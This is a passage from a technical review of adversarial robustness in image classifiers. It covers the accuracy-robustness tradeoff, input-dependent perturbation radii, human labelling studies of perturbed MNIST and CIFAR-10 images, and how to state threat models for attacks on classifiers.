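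Whether the defender learns which distance applies before or after training also matters. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task in which each input contains three encrypted copies of its label, each with its own very long key. The distance determines which of the three copies an attacker can alter. If the defender knows the distance before training, a small model can store the key to a safe copy. If the attacker chooses the distance afterwards, a model with room for only one key fails, because the attacker alters the copy that the model reads. A model that stores all three keys can take a majority vote. The task is artificial, but it proves that uncertainty about the right distance can force a model to be larger.

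### The claimed conflict between accuracy and robustness

The fixed radius also underlies a long dispute over whether adversarial training has to lower clean accuracy. It usually does, and *Generalist++* (2025) still lists this loss among the method's persistent problems. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that the loss can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

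The proof is for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. For example, there could be 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time.

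An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the averages of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on them then drops from over 99% accuracy to under 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier on this task with ordinary error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

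After the attack, a typical +1 input has a strong feature that still points to +1 and weak features that now point to −1. The 5% of unattacked −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong look exactly like this. A classifier with 99% accuracy must predict −1 for most of those inputs, so it must also predict −1 for the attacked input.

This explanation also suggests that the model's answer may not be a mistake. Given everything in the attacked input, −1 is nearly always the more probable label. With the numbers above, the attack changes the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer for about 99% of inputs. If that classifier is the oracle, the attack changes the true label for those inputs, and a model is right to change its answer.

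### The reply from Suggala and colleagues

Suggala and colleagues make this objection in general form. They train a classifier f to minimise a weighted sum:

R(f) + λ · R_adv(f)

Here R is the ordinary error rate, R_adv counts the extra errors an attacker can cause without changing the oracle's label, and the weight λ can be any non-negative number. Their Theorem 1 states that if the oracle is a Bayes-optimal classifier and f may be any function, every f that minimises the sum is also Bayes-optimal. The oracle minimises both terms, so they don't conflict. It has the lowest possible R, and its R_adv is zero because R_adv only covers changes that keep the oracle's label, and so its answer, the same. Any f with the same sum must also have the lowest possible R.

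Theorem 2 uses the usual ball, without the rule against changing the label. The result still holds under the margin condition that almost no input has a differently labelled neighbour within ε. Theorem 3 extends this to noisy labels. Suggala and colleagues tested it on points in two separate squares, where 70% of the points in each square had the more common label. Training with a radius no larger than the margin of 1 gave a 30% error rate, the lowest possible.

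Theorem 4 covers the case where the margin condition fails. Above some value of λ, the classifiers that minimise the sum are no longer Bayes-optimal. The line from 0 to 10 shows how this happens, with inputs spread evenly and a radius of 0.3:

| Model | Ordinary error | Extra errors, usual ball | Sum at λ = 2 | Sum at λ = 20 | Extra errors, label changes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 5 | 0% | 6% | 12% | 120% | 0% |
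| Switches at 5.3 | 3% | 3% | 9% | 63% | 3% |
| Always returns A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With the usual ball, the perfect model has a higher sum than the displaced model at λ = 2 and a higher sum than the constant model at λ = 20. At λ = 1, the sum is the ordinary robust error, and the perfect and displaced models tie at 6%. A standard test therefore can't distinguish a perfect model from one that misclassifies 3% of inputs. Excluding perturbations that change the true label makes the perfect model's sum zero at every λ.

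Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studies such ties and gives an example with a more serious loss. A rare class makes up 10% of the data and occupies the interval from −0.25 to 0.25. A common class occupies the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. A perfect classifier exists, but its robust error at a radius of 0.125 is 20%. A classifier that always predicts the common class has the lowest possible robust error, 10%, but misclassifies every member of the rare class. Another classifier has the same robust error but assigns the middle of the rare class's interval, from −0.125 to 0.125, to the rare class, which lowers the ordinary error from 10% to 5%. Frank concludes that choosing carefully among equally robust classifiers could reduce the loss of accuracy.

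Whether real data satisfy the margin condition is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues infer from an earlier user study that CIFAR-10 does not satisfy it at L∞ radii above 0.1. They leave open whether it does at smaller radii.

### Conflicts that remain

Theorem 1 assumes a Bayes-optimal oracle. Suppose instead that the oracle for Tsipras and colleagues' task is a person who sees only the strong feature. The attack then doesn't change the true label, but the person disagrees with the labels in the data 5% of the time. Suggala and colleagues accept that R and R_adv conflict again in such cases, because lowering R moves the model towards the labels in the data, while lowering R_adv moves it towards the oracle's. Tsipras and colleagues seem to have a similar case in mind, since they expect people to ignore the perturbations and suggest that models sometimes beat people by using features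 that people ignore. Models can't easily beat people in this way if people supplied the labels. It is more plausible when a label records a later event, such as whether a patient fell ill.

The theorems also assume unlimited data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that if the right answer is constant within each ball, ordinary and robust training reach the same classifier as the data grow without limit. Any remaining gap then comes from having too few examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives an example of fitting a curve to a few points, where forcing the curve to be flat around each point can bend it badly elsewhere. The paper proposes fitting an ordinary model first, then training a second one to match it on unlabelled inputs while staying constant under small changes. For linear models, this gives robustness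 without raising the ordinary error.

Experiments don't fit the limited-data explanation neatly. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it with many. If scarcity were the only cause, more data should reduce the loss of accuracy. The full datasets may still be too small for the theory to apply, or some images within the radius may have a different true label.

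Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when a model is too simple. Suggala and colleagues describe a task in which the most accurate linear classifier limited to half the features is within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible error, but an attacker can cause extra errors on more than 95% of inputs. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a complementary result for classifiers that can take any shape. Under the standard robust error with a fixed radius ε, the distance between the best robust boundary and the Bayes-optimal one is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

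Their theorem requires one class to become clearly more probable farther from the boundary. It allows the boundary to move, so it doesn't contradict Theorem 4. The displaced model in the table above is off by exactly ε. They also prove a version for finite data, but the number of examples must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images, ignoring constants, so we can infer little about today's networks from the result.

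Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, attribute part of the loss to overlap between classes. The back of a dog, for example, can look just like a cat. They estimate that no CIFAR-10 classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy; the best model in 2023 reached 62.84%. The top RobustBench entry scores 73.71% against attacks at 8/255, so either those attacks miss many errors or the estimate is too low.

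Overlap alone doesn't create a conflict, as the two squares with 30% noisy labels show. Zhang and Sun's calculation makes the classes overlap more, again because it gives every point in the ball around an image that image's label.

Even when a classifier can be both accurate and robust, accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, because equally accurate classifiers can differ on inputs that never occur in the data. Suggala and colleagues prove that when the data occupy a thin slice of the input space, ordinary training can find a classifier that makes no errors on unmodified inputs but that an attacker can fool on at least 95% of them.

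### Letting the radius depend on the input

If the distance over which the true label stays the same varies between inputs, the radius could vary with it. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) describe data with perfectly separated classes for which a fixed radius slightly above the safe value makes the best robust classifier disagree with the Bayes-optimal one on half of all inputs.

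Their alternative, the adaptive robust loss, compares two balls around each input. Let B_f(x) be the largest ball around x in which the model's answer is constant, and B_g(x) the same for a Bayes-optimal classifier g. The model has a loss of 1 on an example (x, y) if

f(x) ≠ y,  or  B_g(x) is not contained in B_f(x)

and 0 otherwise. The model must therefore keep its answer constant at least as far out as the ideal classifier does. By construction, g never has a higher adaptive loss than ordinary error.

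This depends on g, which nobody knows. As a substitute, Chowdhury and Urner measure the distance ρ from each training point to the nearest training point with a different label, and require a constant answer within c·ρ. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels can't overlap. They give an example with four points in a plane:

| Point | Label | ρ | Radius at c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
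| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

A horizontal boundary at height 1 passes the standard test at a radius of 0.1, the largest radius that works for all four points. But the boundary is needlessly close to the point (1, 0.9), so it fails the adaptive version of the test, which requires a boundary that rises on the right.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, use regions that need not be balls. Their ideal classifier copies the Bayes-optimal one wherever data occur and gives any other input the label of the nearest input that does occur. If S₋ is the set of data inputs whose Bayes-optimal label is not x's, including exact ties, the region around x is

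V(x)  =  { x′ : dist(x, x′) < dist(x′, S₋) }

This contains every point that is closer to x than to any data of the other class. Suppose the data lie between 0 and 3, labelled A, and between 7 and 10, labelled B. The ideal boundary is at 5, and the definitions permit the following changes:

| Input | Fixed radius of 2 | Chowdhury and Urner, with g known | Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|---|
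| 0 | −2 to 2 | −5 to 5 | Everything below 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | −1 to 5 | Everything below 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | Everything below 5 |

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their ideal classifier is constant over these regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input. They also prove that a vote among the k nearest training points approaches this ideal as the training set grows, where k must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of points.

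Both definitions stop requiring invariance errors only if the distance gives sensible labels to inputs that don't occur in the data. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered digits. In that case, the altered 3 that people read as a 5 takes the label of the nearest genuine MNIST digit in L0. A genuine 3 differs from it in only 20 pixels, so unless a genuine 5 is closer, the ideal classifier also labels the altered digit a 3.

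Training points are an imperfect substitute because the nearest differently labelled image in a dataset is further away than the nearest possible one. Tramèr and colleagues' program aligned a digit with the nearest training digit of another class, then removed the changes that people didn't need in order to recognise the new digit. This halved the number of altered pixels on average. A radius of half the distance to the nearest training digit would therefore still include many images that people label differently.

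### Newer proposals

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, keep the fixed ball and change the label inside it. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the labels at x, q(x) the model's probabilities, and D a distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual robust loss and their replacement, SCORE, are:

usual  =  E [ max over x′ near x of D( p(x), q(x′) ) ]

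SCORE  =  E [ max over x′ near x of D( p(x′), q(x′) ) ]

SCORE applies the error-region definition to probabilities. A model that outputs the true probabilities p has a SCORE of zero, but its usual robust loss is C, the average of the largest change in p within each ball. Pang and colleagues prove that SCORE lies between |usual − C| and usual + C. Pushing the usual loss below C therefore makes SCORE rise again, because the model becomes smoother than the truth. In a small artificial task where they knew p, SCORE began to rise again at about the predicted point, C ≈ 0.12.

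For real images nobody knows p(x′), and Pang and colleagues' estimates of the quantities they needed were too noisy to use. They instead minimised the upper bound, which amounts to using the usual loss with a different D. Their models ranked among the best on RobustBench at the time, but the training still compared each altered image with the original image's label.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a measure called Projected Displacement, which takes direction into account. A direction u from x is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and g(x, u) is how far one can go before that happens. The threat of a change δ is

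threat(x, δ)  =  max over unsafe u of  max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the input in the direction u. On the line with a boundary at 5, only moves to the right are unsafe, so a threat limit of 1 permits everything up to 5 from any starting point below it. The paper proves that every change of label has a threat above 1, so the true labelling rule passes its own robustness test.

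Computing this exactly also requires the true labels of all inputs. The practical version takes 50 representative training images from each of the other classes, treats the direction to each image as unsafe, and sets g to half the distance to that image. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it assigned low threats to most of the common corruptions, such as blur and noise, and high threats to replacing a photograph with one from another class. It did about as well as DreamSim but doesn't need a pretrained network.

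However, swapping in an entire photograph is an easy test. Under the practical version, any change with an L2 size below half the distance to the nearest representative image has a threat below 1, whatever the changed image shows. The change that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple had an L2 size of 19, so it would count as safe unless a representative image lay within 38 of the original. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224, an image that close would typically differ from the original by only about a tenth of the full range per colour value.

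Certified defences have also begun to adapt to the input. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. More noise gives guarantees at larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to choose the amount of noise for each image. At a radius of 0.75, this gave a 20% relative improvement over earlier input-dependent methods. But a larger certified radius can include more images whose true label has changed.

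Despite these proposals, Salvatore and colleagues (2026) still use a fixed radius, and so does *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory.

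## What people see in images perturbed within standard limits

Researchers can test whether a radius preserves the true label by altering images within it and asking people what they see. Two studies did this, on handwritten digits in 2020 and on small colour photographs in 2024. In both, people no longer gave some of the altered images their original label, but this happened much more often in one study than in the other.

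### Handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues drew 100 random digits from the MNIST test set and altered each in three ways: by changing as few pixels as possible, by changing each pixel's value by at most 0.3, and by doing the same with a limit of 0.4. Their program made each digit more like a closely matching training digit of another class. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the distance limit.

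Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of its labellers gave it the same new label.

| Digits | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% |
| L0, by program | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Careless labelling can't explain these numbers, because for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, everyone who saw the digit agreed on its label. The successful L0 alterations changed a median of 25 pixels, so at least half were within the 25-pixel limit that Tramèr and colleagues used to score L0 defences. Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ radius of 0.3 to train their MNIST model.

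At a limit of 0.4, a person editing images by hand changed the label people gave a digit more than twice as often as the program did. The program's search missed many possible changes, and its percentages therefore underestimate how many digits can be altered within the limit in a way that changes the label people give them.

The weak point is the small number of votes per digit. Forty people made about 2,000 judgements of at least 350 altered digits, an average of fewer than six per digit. If half of all people would read a digit the new way, five votes from randomly chosen people would still pass the 70% threshold about 19% of the time. Some labels are probably wrong, but this effect is too small to produce a rate of 88%.

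Tramèr and colleagues next ran existing models on the digits that people had relabelled. At a radius of 0.3, the models that did best on the standard test did worst by the new labels. (ABS and Binary-ABS are earlier digit classifiers built to be robust.)

| Model | Standard robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
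| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The last column covers only 21 digits, so the undefended model's 33% is seven of them. But the program never queried any of these models, so nobody had tailored the digits to defeat the robust ones. Tramèr and colleagues also trained their own models at increasing radii, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on the relabelled digits than an undefended model.

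### A correct proof about the wrong label

They then tested the certified model, which is proven robust on at least 87% of test digits within an L∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at that radius, the model returned the original label for 96% and matched the labels people gave the altered digits for 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched people's labels for 12%.

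People relabelled 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that never changed its answer would score 63% and 12%. Tramèr and colleagues describe 12% as no better than chance, which is true of the number, but the certified model got that score without guessing, by keeping its answers fixed as its certificate guaranteed.

The certificate is still mathematically correct, because it guarantees only that the model will give the altered digit the original digit's label, and the proof doesn't depend on what the altered digit looks like. A model that first rounded every pixel to black or white could meet the same guarantee, since a change of 0.4 can't push a pure black or white pixel past the halfway point.

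If a digit is certified, the model is guaranteed to give the same label to every image within the perturbation limit. If people read one of those images as a different digit, the model must be wrong about it. If 87% of digits are certified and 88% have such an image within the limit, then at least 75% are certified and have one. The 88% figure comes from 50 digits, so the bound is rough, but a classifier that did better on the same altered digits would have to break the guarantee.

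### Small photographs

MNIST is an easy target because its perturbation limits are large. The leaderboard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about a tenth of the 0.3 used for MNIST. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked the labels of CIFAR-10 images perturbed at that 8/255 limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Their best model had 73.71% robust accuracy, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

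On 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One began as a photograph of a horse and ended up looking like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, and they call the rest ambiguous because no object in them is clear enough to name.

Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the model's score to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%. The estimate for people also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between the model and people grows only slightly, from 16.75 to 16.97 points.

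That comparison favours the people, however. The three people labelled only the images the model had failed on, and the estimate of human accuracy assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. The attack had also optimised every image against the model, and nobody ran an equivalent attack on the people. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the human figures as upper bounds.

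The labellers were members of the research team. Knowing CIFAR-10 well probably helped them, but three people are a small sample. GPT-4 chose the original label for only 44% of the attacked images, yet its vote had the same weight as that of a person who was unsure. The team has put some of the images in an online quiz so that others can add to the estimate.

Some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The 2,629 failures include 632 images that the model gets wrong without any attack. People averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images and, if the reported 25% drop means percentage points, about 89% on the clean versions. Any original difficulty matters less for the deceptive images, whose clean versions showed a different class much more plainly.

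### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the human study to explain a prediction. They had trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For training images as good as real ones, it is approximately

loss  =  6.69 / N^0.24  +  9.89 / D^0.23  +  0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. Their conversion from loss to accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which gives 89.8% at a loss of 0.48. By this estimate no amount of scale would take the standard method past about 90%. Even reaching human performance would take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

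They take the closeness of the predicted 89.8% to the human 90.46% as support for both figures. This support is weaker than it looks, because the prediction extrapolates far from the models they trained. A second formula, fitted to more of their data, has a floor of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 86.8%. The human figure could also change, since it depends on which model the attack targeted.

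The leaderboard has barely changed in two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 73.71% model as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. In a copy of Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, a model called MeanSparse is second, at 73.10%. Bunzel (July 2026) instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. The two figures for MeanSparse probably differ because Bunzel used the score from the standard set of attacks, while the leaderboard's maintainers prefer the lowest score from any known attack.

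In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher result than those in the table. Their model, which uses a different type of network, reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' labels don't cover either model's failures, because each attack produces different images.

### Larger pictures and larger changes

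Other studies found stronger effects on people, mostly with perturbations larger than the usual limits. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter in which L∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the leaderboard limit, reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online, showed them photographs of 224 by 224 pixels for a fifth of a second each, and asked which of nine animal categories each one belonged to. They allowed changes of up to 30 in L2 distance. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising an object.

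People no longer named the original animal in about 90% of their answers when the changes came from attacking an adversarially trained network, but their answers hardly changed when the attack was on an ordinary network. Gaziv and colleagues also tried to make people see a chosen animal, such as a cat in place of a dog, and succeeded 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal, within the same distance of the original image, had almost no effect.

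The 60% figure is better evidence of a changed label than the 90% figure. People had to pick one of nine animals, so anyone who couldn't recognize the animal would usually have guessed wrong, but most of them wouldn't have all guessed the target animal. The short viewing time matters less than in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, since the effect was much the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

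Gaziv and colleagues had trained the network at a radius of 3, so a distance of 30 is ten times that radius. The chosen animal's share of answers first exceeded 10% at a distance of about 9, three times the training radius. Their experiment shows that people's answers are less stable than researchers had assumed, but it doesn't show that labels change within the training radius.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two pictures attacked at 8/255 and a short list of classes. Most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort selected both the pictures and the list of answers, so this shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

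Fort wrote the note mainly to correct an earlier attack on the same defence. The attack's code started each round from the previous round's output, so changes of 8/255 could add up to 160/255 over 20 rounds. The reported near-zero robust accuracy came from images far outside the stated limit. Researchers have to check that images are within a standard radius before asking people whether that radius preserves labels.

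Most other recent studies with human participants asked whether images looked modified, which doesn't establish what the images show. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether each of 50 images had been perturbed. The paper's example of a highly perturbed image was changed by 8/255, the leaderboard limit, so changes of that size can be visible. The SCOOTER studies asked the same kind of question. Borji asked people to name the class, but at L2 distances of up to 16, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5.

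### Why attacks on robust models fool people

An attack alters an image in whatever way most affects the model's output for a given perturbation size. Against an ordinary network, this usually means adding a faint pattern that people don't notice. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore such patterns, so an attacker has to make other changes, many of which people can see.

Suppose each input has two features, a coarse shape u and a fine pattern w, and people classify it only by whether u is positive. An ordinary model classifies it by whether u + 10w is positive. An attacker can change an input with u = 0.2 and w = 0 by up to 0.3 in L2 distance. The most effective attack on the model puts nearly all of the change into w, which counts ten times as much as u. This flips the model's answer but lowers u only to 0.17, so people still classify the input as before.

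An attack on a robust model that uses only u has to put its whole change into u, which falls to −0.1. The model then changes its answer, and so do people. The model agrees with people on every input, so every failure that a standard test records for it is a mistake in the test.

Real networks are somewhere between these two. Gaziv and colleagues point to earlier findings that adversarially trained networks have internal activity more like that of the primate visual system than ordinary networks do. The resemblance is incomplete, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did for their answers to shift as much. More robust training didn't always help either. Networks trained at a radius of 3 produced changes that affected people more efficiently than those from networks trained at 1 or 10.

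If this explanation is right, invalid images should make up a growing share of failures as models improve. They were 28% of the failures for Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. Measuring this share across a series of weaker and stronger models would test the explanation directly, but nobody has published that measurement.

The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after being perturbed by the weaker attack used in training. Adversarial training would still teach the network to label it a horse.

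### Scores when some of the answers are wrong

If some of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score below 100%. The standard CIFAR-10 test would mark a model that agreed with people on every image wrong on about 284 deceptive images, so that model could score at most about 97%. Any model that scored higher would have to be wrong about some of those images.

On MNIST, existing models have already passed that point. The hand-made digits at a radius of 0.3 suggest that about 26% of digits have a neighbour that people label differently, so a perfect model could score at most about 74%. The adversarially trained model scored 92%. Even allowing for the small sample of 50 digits, some of the answers counted as correct in that 92% must be ones that people would call wrong.

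Deleting the invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, is an improvement but doesn't give the true score. An invalid image shows that one attack on one photograph produced an unfair test. A different change to the same photograph, also within 8/255, might leave a clear picture of a cat that the model classifies as a bird. The model's score would stay at 73.71% if all 727 photographs had such a change and rise to 80.98% if none did.

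Both figures also count all 7,371 of the model's successes as correct, although nobody relabelled the attacked versions of those images. If an attack turned a horse into a dog and the model still classified the image as a horse, the benchmark counted that as a success, and correcting it would lower the score.

Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little. Wu and colleagues' model, at 74.97%, classifies 126 more images correctly than the model at 73.71%, but the labels of 727 images are in dispute for the lower-scoring model alone. Larger differences are more reliable. An ordinary classifier scores 0% on the same test, and 727 disputed images can't account for a gap of more than 7,000.

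## Stating what an attacker may do and what counts as success

The 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 describes an attacker who can only make small changes to a random test photograph. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed this kind of attacker. The papers that claimed to improve security rarely discussed a real system where such an attacker might exist. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state a threat model, a description of the attacker that covers at least four things:

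- The goal: some attackers need one particular error, such as a cat labelled as a dog, and others are content with any error.
- The attacker's knowledge: some attackers have the model's parameters and training data, and others can only submit inputs and see the answers.
- The starting point: the attacker may have to alter a randomly drawn input, or may be free to choose one or build one from nothing.
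- The permitted changes: these range from changes nobody can notice to any change at all.

The order of moves also matters. If attackers commit to a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Most papers assume the defender goes first and has to resist whatever attackers design afterwards.

Gilmer and colleagues equate success with causing a labelling error, which is the error-region condition f(x*) ≠ O(x*), where x* is the input the attacker finally submits. This condition doesn't include the starting point, but the starting point still has to be part of the threat model because it limits which x* the attacker can reach.

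### Two routes to one malicious file

Suppose a filter checks files for ten suspicious surface features and labels a file malicious if it has six or more. The true label depends only on whether the file does damage when someone opens it. A typical malicious file has nine of the features and a typical harmless file has one. An attacker wants a damaging file that the filter labels harmless, and can make one in two ways:

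| Starting file | Alteration | Changes | True label | Filter's label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, nine features | Remove four features | 4 | Malicious to malicious | Malicious to harmless | Sensitivity |
| Harmless, one feature | Add the damaging code | 1 | Harmless to malicious | Harmless to harmless | Invariance |

Anyone who opens either finished file suffers the same damage. If the attacker removed eight features from the malicious file instead of four, the two routes could produce identical files.

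Suppose a robustness test allows three changes to a file. If the test starts only from typical malicious files, no attack succeeds and the filter gets a perfect score. If it starts from typical harmless files, a single change succeeds every time, but the tester has to run the altered file to see this, because the filter's answer hasn't changed.

Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen malicious file, though at least two papers on defences assumed they would. Malware authors control the whole file and only need it to work.

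The best choice of model can depend on which route attackers prefer. Rauter and colleagues tested digit classifiers on 100 sensitivity attacks and 100 invariance attacks:

| Training | Accuracy on sensitivity attacks | Accuracy on invariance attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of attack at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Based on these figures, training on both kinds of attack gives the highest average accuracy if invariance attacks make up between about 43% and 90% of all attacks. Below that range, ordinary adversarial training is better, and above it, an undefended model is better. The thresholds are rough because the test sets are small, but accuracy against one kind of attack is clearly not enough to decide which model to use.

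### Five kinds of permitted change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit, and look for a real case of each:

| Permitted input | Example | What a tester must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a given input | None found | People can't tell the two apart |
| Same content as a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | Viewers can still watch the match |
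| Anything that looks unsuspicious | A banned person in disguise, walking past guards and a face-recognition camera | The guards would notice nothing odd |
| Anything with a required content | Spam or malware | The advertisement is readable, or the code works |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | The phone unlocked |

If people can't distinguish an altered image from the original, it has the original's label, so nobody needs to label it again. But the tester still needs an experiment to show that people can't tell them apart. For the boxing match, someone has to watch the altered stream to judge it. For malware, a machine test can replace the human judge. No judge is needed for the stolen phone, because the true label is "not the owner" whatever the thief holds up to the camera.

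The score should also depend on whether attackers can choose their starting point. If they must start from a randomly drawn input, a sensible score is the share of inputs they can turn into errors. Spammers can choose their starting point and reuse whatever works, so it makes more sense to measure how much effort their first success takes.

Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing case in which an attacker's change had to be indistinguishable from the original. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, but they can usually use a visible change if an invisible one fails. For example, many papers describe the risk that subtle stickers will make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, which needs no knowledge of machine learning. A classifier that reports no stop sign would then label the image correctly, but the car should still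 stop. In this case the oracle has to judge what the car does, because a correct image label doesn't prevent a crash.

An attacker may not need to change an input at all and can instead submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a defended model, misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered test images, so the attack takes about 16 attempts on average. The undefended classifier on the same leaderboard takes about 19, so the defended model is slightly easier to attack this way.

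Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that researchers should weigh clean accuracy against accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers will be present. With the leaderboard's figures, the defended model has the higher overall accuracy once attackers supply more than about 1.5% of inputs. This favours the defence only if attackers stay within the 8/255 ball and the images in it keep their labels.

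### A contest without a starting image

Brown and colleagues proposed a bird-or-bicycle contest that doesn't specify a starting image. Attackers receive the model's code and parameters and can begin with a bird, a bicycle or a blank canvas, so the contest covers both sensitivity and invariance errors.

A single successful attack defeats the model. The first model to survive 90 days of attacks would win half of the prize money. Since a model may abstain on any attack image, one that always abstained could never be defeated. Brown and colleagues therefore require each model to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly.

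At least three judges must agree on each picture, and the bird or bicycle must be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the image. These rules prevent most arguments about the true label, but they also exclude many pictures that aren't ambiguous, so a model could win the contest and still mistake a bird behind a branch for a bicycle.

The contest also treats abstaining as safe. This is reasonable for one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a home assistant that can ask its owner to repeat a command. For a car approaching a pedestrian, abstaining is safe only if it makes the car brake.

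### Keeping the altered inputs valid

Most researchers still start from labelled images, so they need some assurance that the changes they allow don't alter the true label.

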